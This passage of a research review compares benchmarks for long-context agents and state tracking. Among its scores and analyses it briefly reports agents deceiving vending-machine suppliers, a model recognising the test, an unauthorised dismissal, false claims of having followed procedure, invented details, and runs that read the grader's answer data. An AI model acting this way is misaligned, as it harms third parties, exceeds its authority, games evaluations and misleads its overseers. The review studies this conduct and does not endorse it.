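Fang and colleagues compute the measure from the input text alone, without using anything a model writes, so anyone could also compute it for a RULER prompt or a chat history. If the measure explains the difficulty, a benchmark maker could reproduce that difficulty in a text with no agent in it. This explanation would fit the computation claim but would not support the own-actions claim, because it does not involve interaction.

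### A player that is a program

A rule-based simulator played the games, so the logs also lack an agent's own reasoning. The logs that Fang and colleagues print have stock sentences such as "Filtering based on new constraints" where a real agent would write out its thoughts. They contain no plans, notes or mistaken beliefs that could help or mislead a reader.

Fang and colleagues made the simulated player imperfect. Its settings can make it forget older conditions, leave some conditions out of a search, or relax them at random. They explain that relaxing conditions keeps the game from ending too quickly and so allows longer logs. A competent player would probably need few rounds, since one search in the six-item example leaves only two candidates. A log with hundreds of rounds records very poor play, and its length comes mostly from the simulator's settings.

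A model answering questions about another agent's recorded run can't change what happens in that run. If it were playing the game itself, it could keep a list of remaining candidates, repeat a search whose results it had lost track of, or choose guesses that narrow that list quickly. It could also make a mistake and then build on it, an effect that needs separate experiments.

The paper's comparison with earlier benchmarks is consistent with this narrower reading. Fang and colleagues compare AgentLongBench with 21 other benchmarks on six features besides length. They credit both RULER and LongMemEval with state tracking. They mark RULER as lacking only an evolving context and tool-use logs, and Michelangelo as lacking only tool-use logs. AgentLongBench is the only benchmark they mark as having tool-use logs, so its main novelty in this comparison is the kind of text it uses.

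A new kind of text can still be worth testing, since StateBench found that wording alone can change a small model's score a great deal. Not everyone agrees that AgentLongBench tests more than retrieval. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of recalling details from synthetic agent histories, but also says it covers dynamic state tracking.

### Logs of real agents

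Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, avoid the problem of the simulated player by using runs from existing agent benchmarks. The runs cover web browsing, software engineering, database queries, games, simulated household tasks and open-ended tool use. They average 57,000 tokens. Graduate students with experience of agent research wrote 12 questions for each of 208 runs, and a second annotator checked them. The four kinds of question cover recall, cause and effect, updates to the state, and condensing the log to its essentials. Here are the scores of some models that read the whole log:

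| Model | Recall | State updating | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.4% | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.5% | 65.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5% | 49.0% | 51.8% |

Every model in the table did worse on state updating than on recall, as the computation claim predicts, but by only 4 to 13 points. The frontier models tested in StateBench fell from near-perfect scores to chance. Real runs may contain fewer updates that affect any one answer, and the two sets of questions may differ in other ways, since nobody matched them for difficulty.

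AMA-Bench also has a synthetic part, which includes the control that AgentLongBench lacks. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects, software can identify the smallest set of turns that contains all the evidence for a question. When Zhao and colleagues supplied only those turns, accuracy was 46%, so better retrieval alone couldn't have fixed the remaining errors. Four memory systems that had to process the whole run and find the evidence scored between 20% and 26%, so retrieval failures and lossy notes lowered accuracy by another 20 to 26 points.

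A study with a newer model suggests the same thing. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) fed AMA-Bench runs piece by piece to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with a context window of 32,768 tokens. The model didn't see the questions until the end, and had to summarise or drop earlier material as it read. In one condition it could also search a complete copy of what it had read. The researchers trained the model separately for each condition and ran the same comparison on ContextBench, where the answers are exact values and log entries from long streams of records.

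| Questions | Summaries only | Summaries and a searchable log |
|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench runs | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| ContextBench, stored values | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| ContextBench, finding and counting log entries | 6.6% | 95.3% |

With the search tool, the model solved ContextBench almost completely, but the tool made no clear difference on the agent runs. Yang and colleagues explain that many AMA-Bench questions concern causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. But more than half of the answers were wrong both with and without the tool. If the summaries preserved the information and the log could supply whatever they missed, the model was probably failing to work out the answers. It may also have searched for the wrong things, since the tool finds only text that matches a pattern. A larger model might be better at both.

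Good results on one kind of fixed text don't always carry over to another. Mem0 scored 94.4% on LongMemEval's chat histories in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. On AMA-Bench, Zhao and colleagues measured 21.0% for Mem0 with Qwen3-32B, compared with 51.8% for the same model reading the log directly. The two Mem0 results come from different models and perhaps different versions of the software, so the size of the drop isn't precise. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the drop from a score on chat histories.

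Some later systems do beat plain reading. Zhao and colleagues' design, which records which actions caused which changes, scored 57.2%. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) introduced TallyMem, which gives the model computed results as well as retrieved text, and reported a score of 71.1% with Qwen3-32B, against 65.0% for the model alone, though some of the runs were also used to develop TallyMem. That 65.0% is 13 points above what Zhao and colleagues got with the same model and questions. Because this difference is bigger than TallyMem's 6.1-point lead, scores from separate studies of AMA-Bench shouldn't be ranked together.

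LongMemEval-V2 uses far longer records, with up to 500 runs and 115 million tokens per question. The runs come from web agents built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, working in online shops, a forum and a business-software site. The benchmark's 451 questions test whether a memory system has learned how these sites work, and one category is "dynamic state tracking". Wu and colleagues define this as understanding how the environment changes, given its state and an action. That is closer to learning a site's rules than to working out its current state.

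These questions are fairly easy for a model that already has the evidence. Given the relevant moments and a set of notes, GPT-5.4 mini answered 84.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.0% of the questions about fixed features of a site. A coding agent that received the right runs as files scored 94.7% on these questions and 98.6% on the fixed-feature ones. When the same type of agent had to search all the runs, it scored 69.3% overall, or 72.5% with extra guidance. Most of the difficulty in LongMemEval-V2 therefore seems to lie in finding the right few runs among hundreds.

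### What recording a run keeps and loses

A recorded run gives every model the same text. In a live test, a weaker agent may produce a longer, messier log, which makes its job even harder. Zeng and colleagues can control length in their live benchmark only indirectly, by enlarging the environment while keeping the task the same. Recordings are also quicker to use. Zhao and colleagues could ask a model all their questions in parallel, whereas a live task takes 80 to 100 sequential steps. A researcher can also stop a recording at any point and ask the model what is true at that point, which shows where it loses track.

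*TrajLong* (2026) takes advantage of this last point. It turns runs from software development and office work into separate retrieval and state-tracking questions, including "snapshot" questions about the state at a particular moment. AgentLongBench lacks matched questions like these on the same log. However, TrajLong uses them to train models. As more developers do the same, scores on recorded-run benchmarks may rise partly because models have practised this kind of question.

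Zhao and colleagues couldn't inspect the environments behind their real runs, so they wrote questions whose answers have explicit evidence in the logs. This rules out cases like the failed warehouse transfer, where the tool reported success but the database showed that the transfer had failed. In AgentLongBench, the game's feedback is always correct. A model could therefore get a perfect score on either benchmark even if it treats every false success message as true.

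Questions about recorded runs also give an agent no credit for making its own job easier, for instance by checking the database after each change or keeping a running total. A model that would never have lost track in its own run may get a low score for failing to follow another agent's run.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether accuracy on questions about recorded runs predicts success in live tasks. They gave one Qwen3-32B agent six different memory set-ups, one of which was the full log, and had it play TextWorld, a text adventure, and solve database tasks from Spider2. Across the six set-ups, question accuracy correlated with task success at 0.96 in TextWorld and 0.98 on Spider2. The TextWorld correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups, because the agent answered 12–14% of the questions correctly with four of the set-ups and 33% and 40% with the other two. On Spider2, question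 accuracy ranged from 13% to 57%, but task success only from 16% to 26%. The experiment supports using recorded runs to choose a memory system for a given model, but because it tested only one model, it doesn't show whether recorded runs would rank different models correctly.

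## Tests in live environments

In a live benchmark, the agent chooses what to read and makes the changes itself. If it never opens the right file, the answer never enters its context, which can't happen to a model that receives a finished log. Live tests can therefore expose failures that fixed texts can't, but the reason an agent failed is harder to identify.

### How LOCA-bench controls length

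Zeng and colleagues released LOCA-bench in February 2026. Its 15 tasks come from Toolathlon, an earlier agent benchmark, and resemble office work. In one task, the agent must list all required final exams in an Excel file, sorted by start time. Some exams appear in announcements on Canvas, a website for managing courses, and others only in emails. There are also unrelated announcements and courses without exams.

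The agents use mock servers that Zeng and colleagues wrote in place of Canvas and services such as Google Calendar, the database BigQuery and the online-shop software WooCommerce. Each mock server is a local database that accepts the same requests as the real service and replies in the same format. A program can fill it with as much data as the test requires. For the exam task, the program takes as input the number of courses and the share of exams that appear only in emails, and writes the announcements and emails from templates.

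A script measures the size of the environment by making the calls that an agent would need. It fetches every course, announcement and relevant email, joins the replies and counts the tokens. Zeng and colleagues call this count the environment description length. It measures how much there is to read, which can differ a lot from how much an agent reads. The task prompt stays the same however large the environment is.

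Each task comes in seven lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random seeds at each length, for a total of 525 samples. After a run, a script compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, and the agent scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the exam task, an agent that leaves out a single exam scores 0.

### Scores from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens

The table shows the percentage of the 75 samples at each length that each model solved in a plain loop, without any context management.

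| Model | Context window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
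| MiniMax M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Every model fell steeply. Claude went from first place at 8,000 tokens to third at 256,000, but there it solved 11 tasks to GPT-5.2's 16, a gap that could easily be chance. (Zeng and colleagues also print an average of 68.1% for Claude, but its seven scores average 60.5%.)

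Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran all 525 samples in October. With the plain history as context, Kimi K3 solved 69.7% and GLM-5.3 solved 62.9%, while their predecessors in the table had averaged 31.2% and 35.2%. In a comparison at 256,000 tokens that Lin and colleagues published in August, MiniMax M3 scored 49.3% in a plain loop, and their own system, Scroll, scored 86.7% with a different model. The February scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they are still useful for working out why scores fall, because Zeng and colleagues also recorded how much each agent read.

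### Why the scores fall

Zeng and colleagues read the trajectories and describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short contexts:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Weaker reasoning across sources | In the exam task, the agent listed the exams from the Canvas announcements and ignored those in the emails |
| Missed instructions | The agent had to keep a file's column names, but changed "A_conversion %" to "A_conversion_pct" |
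| Too little exploration | The agent checked a shop's first 100 products, found no match and stopped, though the shop had more than 200 |
| Altered details | The agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 and later wrote it into its code as 2.46 |

None of these examples is a failure of state tracking, because the exams, products and sensor readings don't change during the run. The altered reading is a copying error. In the column-name example, the printed log shows that the agent had already opened the file, so the right names were probably in its context. Zeng and colleagues don't say how common each type of failure was, and other runs may have failed because an agent lost track of its own changes.

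Part of the decline would occur even if long contexts didn't harm the models, because a larger environment usually means more work. Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Folio*, describe a run of the exam task with 160 courses. An agent that handles each course correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get every course right 82% of the time in a 20-course version and 20% of the time in a 160-course version.

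Truncation explains another part, at least for some models. When a run outgrew the model's window, Zeng and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens. DeepSeek's runs averaged 130,000 tokens in the 64,000-token environments, about the size of its window, and 254,000 in the 96,000-token ones. Between those two lengths, its score fell from 45.3% to 16.0%, while GPT-5.2, whose runs fit easily within its window, lost eight points. Claude's runs averaged 1.84 million tokens in the largest environments, nine times its window. An agent in that position has lost most of what it read and can't recover it by tracking state better.

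Truncation can't explain much of the decline for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, whose runs averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens in the largest environments, far below their limits. These two may have stopped reading too early. The table shows how much text the tools returned in an average run, and how many calls the agent made:

| Model | Tool output, 8K | Tool output, 128K | Tool output, 256K | Calls, 8K | Calls, 256K |
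|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11K | 325K | 1,538K | 21 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10K | 111K | 125K | 24 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14K | 94K | 138K | 21 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 13K | 124K | 172K | 30 | 48 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 11K | 81K | 53K | 20 | 33 |

In the smallest environments, every model retrieved more text than the environment description contained. In the largest, GPT-5.2 retrieved about half as much text as the description contained, and MiniMax about a fifth. MiniMax also retrieved less than it had in environments half the size. Claude was the exception, probably because truncation made it fetch the same material repeatedly.

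An agent can sometimes read less and still get the right answer. If it needs a conversion rate from BigQuery, for example, it can have the database calculate the rate without reading the individual clicks. But Zeng and colleagues found agents that mistook one page of results for the whole catalogue, and the levelling-off suggests that this was common.

That leaves weaker reasoning over text the agent has read, which LOCA-bench can't separate from the other causes. One way to separate it would be to join all the tool outputs into a single prompt and ask the model for the finished exam list. Any further loss in the live version would then come from exploration, truncation or tool use. Zeng and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would also test the claim about agents' own actions quite directly, since stopping too early is a clear case of an agent's choices hurting its own context.

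### Gains from context management

Zeng and colleagues also tried several ways of keeping the context short or helping the model manage it, all in the 128,000-token environments:

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
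| Tell the model how much room is left | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Let the model keep notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

One task is worth 1.3 points, so many of these differences amount to one or two tasks. The deletion methods and compaction also had little chance to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because they started only when the context reached 200,000 tokens and these models' ordinary runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000.

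Calling tools from code helped all three models. The agent writes a short program that makes the calls, processes the replies and returns only the result. For example, a program that looks for products low in stock can fetch page after page until none are left. GPT-5.2 solved eight more tasks this way, and its average run shrank from 141,000 to 102,000 tokens. The method gives the model less to read and also keeps it from stopping after the first page, so we can't tell which of these caused the gain.

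### Giving the agent a record of the current state

If agents fail because they lose track of what is true now, an explicit, up-to-date record of the state should help. Luo and colleagues built a system that keeps one. After each tool result, the model updates a list of the relevant objects, their current condition and their relationships, along with what it still has to find out and do. The same model then checks the update for contradictions and missing evidence, and the agent uses the record to choose its next action. If the agent makes no progress for several steps, the system prompts it to stop repeating itself and work on whatever is blocking progress.

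Luo and colleagues also removed the checks and the recovery step in turn. These are the scores over all 525 LOCA-bench samples:

| Model | Plain history | Full system | Without checks | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.7% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9% | 70.9% | 62.7% | 65.7% |

The full system scored 5 to 13 points higher than the plain history. The last column is better evidence about state tracking, because there the agent had a checked record but no help when it got stuck. It gained 4.6 points with Qwen, nothing with Kimi and 2.9 points with GLM. Without the checks, the record barely improved scores, presumably because the model wrote its own mistakes into it.

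These small gains suggest that losing track of the state is a minor cause of failure on LOCA-bench, though a better record might have helped more. The full system also uses far more computation (about five times as many tokens as the plain history on a separate test of diagnosing software faults), so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

A third of the tasks mostly involve operating an environment, such as updating a shop's inventory. Even the full system solved only 36% to 41% of these. Luo and colleagues attribute this to trouble using tools and ordering actions, which an agent can have even when it knows which change to make. They also stopped each run after 100 tool calls. In February, Claude had averaged 94 calls in the largest environments, so the limit may have ended some runs that would have succeeded.

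### Messages that conflict

LOCA-bench fills its environments before the agent starts, and little in them goes out of date. In workplace messages, by contrast, people correct themselves, contradict each other and refer to things they said elsewhere. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 47 cases built around such messages. Each case spreads a software team's history over the chat service Slack, the ticket system Linear and a code repository. The agent has to look up the events with tools and gets the questions one at a time, so that it can't plan for later ones.

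In October 2025, GPT-5 answered about 60% of MEMTRACK's questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 14%. Adding the memory systems Mem0 or Zep made no significant difference. The message histories average only 4,000 tokens, excluding code, so their length can't be the main difficulty. These results add to the evidence that agents can fail to gather and combine scattered information even when there is fairly little of it.

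The paper by Deshpande and colleagues is weaker evidence about state tracking, although its subtitle includes the term. In the case they print, the questions include how many Python files import a certain package and how many functions a file defines. The messages help the agent find the right code, but the answers don't depend on a sequence of changes. The agents also only answer questions, and Deshpande and colleagues leave actions such as filing a ticket or sending a message for future work.

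About 20% of GPT-5's tool calls in MEMTRACK repeated earlier ones, often to reread a ticket or a list of messages several steps later. Deshpande and colleagues count this as a failure to remember. These repeated calls are wasted effort in MEMTRACK because the history doesn't change between calls. In a real workplace, rereading a ticket may be the only way to learn that someone has updated it, so an agent trained to avoid repeated calls could get worse at tracking the current state.

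### Long policies

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that change their environment. The benchmark, from Surge AI, has 65 tasks set in fictional companies with mock email, chat, calendars and other services. Each company has a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and the rules differ from task to task. An average of 13 automatic checks per task examine the final state, and more than a quarter of them check for things the agent should not have done.

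In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three departing employees. The calendar starts with 283 events, so it must end with exactly 286. The handbook's author has changed the procedure by email, and the agent has to follow the email where it conflicts with the handbook.

In another task, the agent should follow the handbook over a newer message. The handbook lets only two named people authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one trial, it searched for authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

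These two cases require the agent to decide which source to believe, which the tests with overwritten values mostly do not. An agent that always believes the handbook fails the first task, and one that always believes the latest message fails the second. Guo and Guo's permission logs had a similar rule about lower-ranking sources, but they listed each event's rank in a uniform format. In these two tasks, the agent has to find the rule in a long document and apply it to an ordinary email.

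Panavas and colleagues ran 30 configurations of 20 models, with four trials per task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting passed 36.2% of trials, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 23.5%. A trial passes only if every check passes, so the scores understate how much of the work the agents did correctly. Allowing one failed check per trial raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to roughly 46%. But some checks matter a great deal on their own, such as whether the right manager approved a payment.

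The context never overflowed in these runs, which averaged 30 tool calls, so truncation didn't cause the failures. In many cases, failed retrieval didn't either. For example, one finance task requires a manager's approval for expenses above $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the account that had approved a $7,500 expense and found that it belonged to the junior analyst who had spent the money. In its later reasoning, the model misidentified the account as the finance controller's and cleared the expense. Its context contained all the facts it needed, along with its own false statement about who owned the account.

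In a medical-billing task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request to an insurer based on laboratory results that had expired the day before. The date was in the file's name, but the model never opened the file. It then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Panavas and colleagues found such reports in nearly every failed run.

### Running a business for a year

The longest runs come from Vending-Bench, in which an agent operates a simulated vending machine. The agent orders goods, sets prices and pays daily fees, so its stock and cash depend on its earlier actions. Backlund and Petersson (2025) used more than 20 million tokens per run in the original version and found that results varied a great deal between runs.

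Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, lasts one simulated year and scores agents by their final bank balance. They start with $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries among the complications. Here are some results from September 2026:

| Model | Average final balance | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 6 |
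| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 6 |

The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than the older Opus 5, but this difference is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's average.

GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are also among the models that fell to chance on StateBench's long lists of self-referential updates, which are the same kind of problem as keeping a stock count. Both still ended the year with many times their starting money, so the test evidently doesn't require an agent to work out thousands of changes internally.

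The balance also depends on behavior unrelated to coherence. Andon Labs reports that all three models in its September post deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 misled them about agreed terms, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A more honest agent that tracked its stock equally well could earn less.

Claude Fable 5.2 may have lost money by recognising the test. According to an Andon Labs post relayed in 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model remembered details from the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and missed wholesale prices. The report ranks it 12th, but this is weak evidence of whether the model kept track of what was in the vending machine.

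### What live tests cost

Scores from live environments are noisy. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro twice on the same 15 LOCA-bench tasks with the same settings, and it solved 14 in one run and 11 in the other. Samples are also small because each run is long. On 75 tasks with the same model, their own scaffold solved 66 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved 59, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.19).

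The scaffold, the software around a model, can matter as much as the model itself. In the same study, published in November 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 49 and 66 of the 75 tasks depending on the scaffold. It also isn't clear which scaffold suits a given model. In *AGENCYBENCH*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 138 tasks, mostly in software development, and found that commercial models did best in their own makers' scaffolds, including Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's. But on LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 34.0% to 26.7% when Zeng and colleagues moved it from a plain loop to Anthropic's scaffold. It had launched subagents without giving them the tools they needed, and later invented some of the missing details.

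An agent with access to files may also find the answers. LOCA-bench includes a scan for runs that read the grader's data. The scan flagged between 8 and 27 of the 75 runs for each scaffold that Ruan and colleagues tested, with the most for Codex. Ruan and colleagues left these runs in the scores, so some of the differences between scaffolds may reflect how often the agent found the answers.

Live tests are also expensive. With ordinary compaction, one of the scaffolds in that study sent the model 14 million input tokens per task, or more than a billion for all 75 tasks, though most were cached tokens, which cost less. Zeng and colleagues tried only one of their six context-management methods on Claude because testing it was so expensive.

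Each model in a live test reads a different text, and more funding would not fix this problem. In LOCA-bench's largest environments, tools returned 29 times as much text to Claude as to MiniMax, yet both scores are listed in the same 256K column.

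## What a model's own earlier output does to its later steps

A low score on a live test doesn't show whether an agent's own output made its later steps worse. Some researchers test this more directly by editing what a model has supposedly said or done and keeping everything else the same. Others give one model's history to another model, or compare replayed runs with live ones.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

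If each step has accuracy p and errors are independent, the chance that all t steps succeed is p^t. For 100 steps, that is 37% at 99% accuracy and 90% at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to estimate how many steps a model can complete without a mistake with probability s. The answer is about ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the run about ten times as long.

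Now suppose errors aren't independent, and a model's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and 5% from then on. It still completes 100 steps flawlessly 37% of the time, because the higher rate only affects runs that already contain a mistake. But the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5, which matters if the agent has to notice and repair them. Averaged over many runs, accuracy falls from 99% at the first step to about 96.5% at the hundredth. Someone who saw only this decline could blame the length of the context. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, a researcher has to control what the history contains.

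### Wrong answers planted in the history

Sinha and colleagues did this with a running total, much like the warehouse's stock count. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the total and state the new total. If "apple" is 17, "chair" is −42 and "river" is 8, the right answers are 17, −25 and −17. The model needs no plan, because each turn tells it which word to use, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

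A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a model wrongly answers −15 at the second turn, −7 at the third still counts as correct because it is the right update from −15. A carried-over error therefore can't lower later scores by itself.

The researchers first ran open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Earlier mistakes can't explain this, because a run's first mistake has none before it.

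Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, smaller models did worse than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

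Larger models handled long histories better than smaller models did, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but got worse as more of those answers were wrong.

With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all were, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but that works in this task because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns.

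This is good evidence that errors in a model's apparent history can lower its accuracy at a fixed length. But the histories were fixed texts that the researchers wrote before the test. A benchmark maker could therefore measure self-conditioning without live interaction by including wrong answers attributed to the model. Needle tests and RULER don't include such answers.

It is less clear how often this happens in real agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These included agents repeating a search that had already failed or misjudging their progress because of something they had written. An agent might also repeat a search because it can't think of a better one, so these percentages don't show that self-conditioning caused the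 failures.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In conversations, models often make the first mistake themselves by guessing what the user hasn't said yet. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and mentions the melting only later.

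The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs for each instruction. A control condition gave the model all the pieces at once as a list. These are the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models at the time:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
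| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one per turn. The paper also describes the drop as one from 90% to 65%, which would be 28%. When models got all the pieces at once, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss, although some of the smallest models lost 8% to 14% from it.

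Laban and colleagues divide the loss into ability and reliability. They measure ability by a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs of an instruction, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Part of this contrast comes from the measures. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those the 90th percentile is 100 whenever a model succeeds at least twice in ten runs. A model whose success rate dropped from 90% to 60% on every instruction would therefore show almost no loss of ability. The two measures do show that models could often still solve the same instruction on another attempt, so receiving it in pieces hadn't made it impossible for them.

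The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then held on to them. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, unlike the thinking models in the running-total task. A model can ignore a wrong total and work from the numbers, but a wrong assumption about what the user wants is harder to discard, particularly once the model has built an answer on it. Reasoning models also wrote longer replies, which gave them more room for assumptions.

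The list condition rules out rewording as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own replies, because it also removes the turns. A smaller experiment comes closer by having the user repeat everything in one message after the last piece, then giving the model another attempt. GPT-4o scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the repetition but below the 90.9% it got from the list alone. The latest user message contained everything the model needed in both the repetition and list conditions, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

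Newer models still show the drop, though it is smaller for the best of them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with scores from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same problem in systems that search for documents. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded, and others found the evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss by training models on such conversations, so the weakness isn't inherent in the technology.

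### Taking the model's replies out

If a model's own replies cause the drop, removing them should restore its score. Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average drop of about 0.19 across the five models.

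The average effect was small, but scores rose by 0.223 on calls to other software and fell by 0.133 on code, where an earlier draft is often useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell. Replacing the replies with equally long filler gave nearly the same result as replacing them with the single word, so the gains didn't come from a shorter history.

The edited conversations may also contain user messages that answer questions no longer in the history, because the simulated user chose and worded each message in response to what the model said. A model may also give a different answer on a second attempt even if nobody edits the conversation. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 selected conversations with one small model, Qwen3 14B. Its score was 0.358 higher when they removed the replies than when they only regenerated the answer, but a selected set can't represent conversations in general.

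Evidence from real chats has a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a second model to look for "context pollution", such as a false fact or faulty code carried over from an earlier reply. It flagged 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2, about 14%. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the pollution disappeared in every case they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is close to true by definition, because a model can't carry over code that is no longer there. Their test on arithmetic problems that arrive in pieces is more informative because it scores the final answer. In that test, omitting the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

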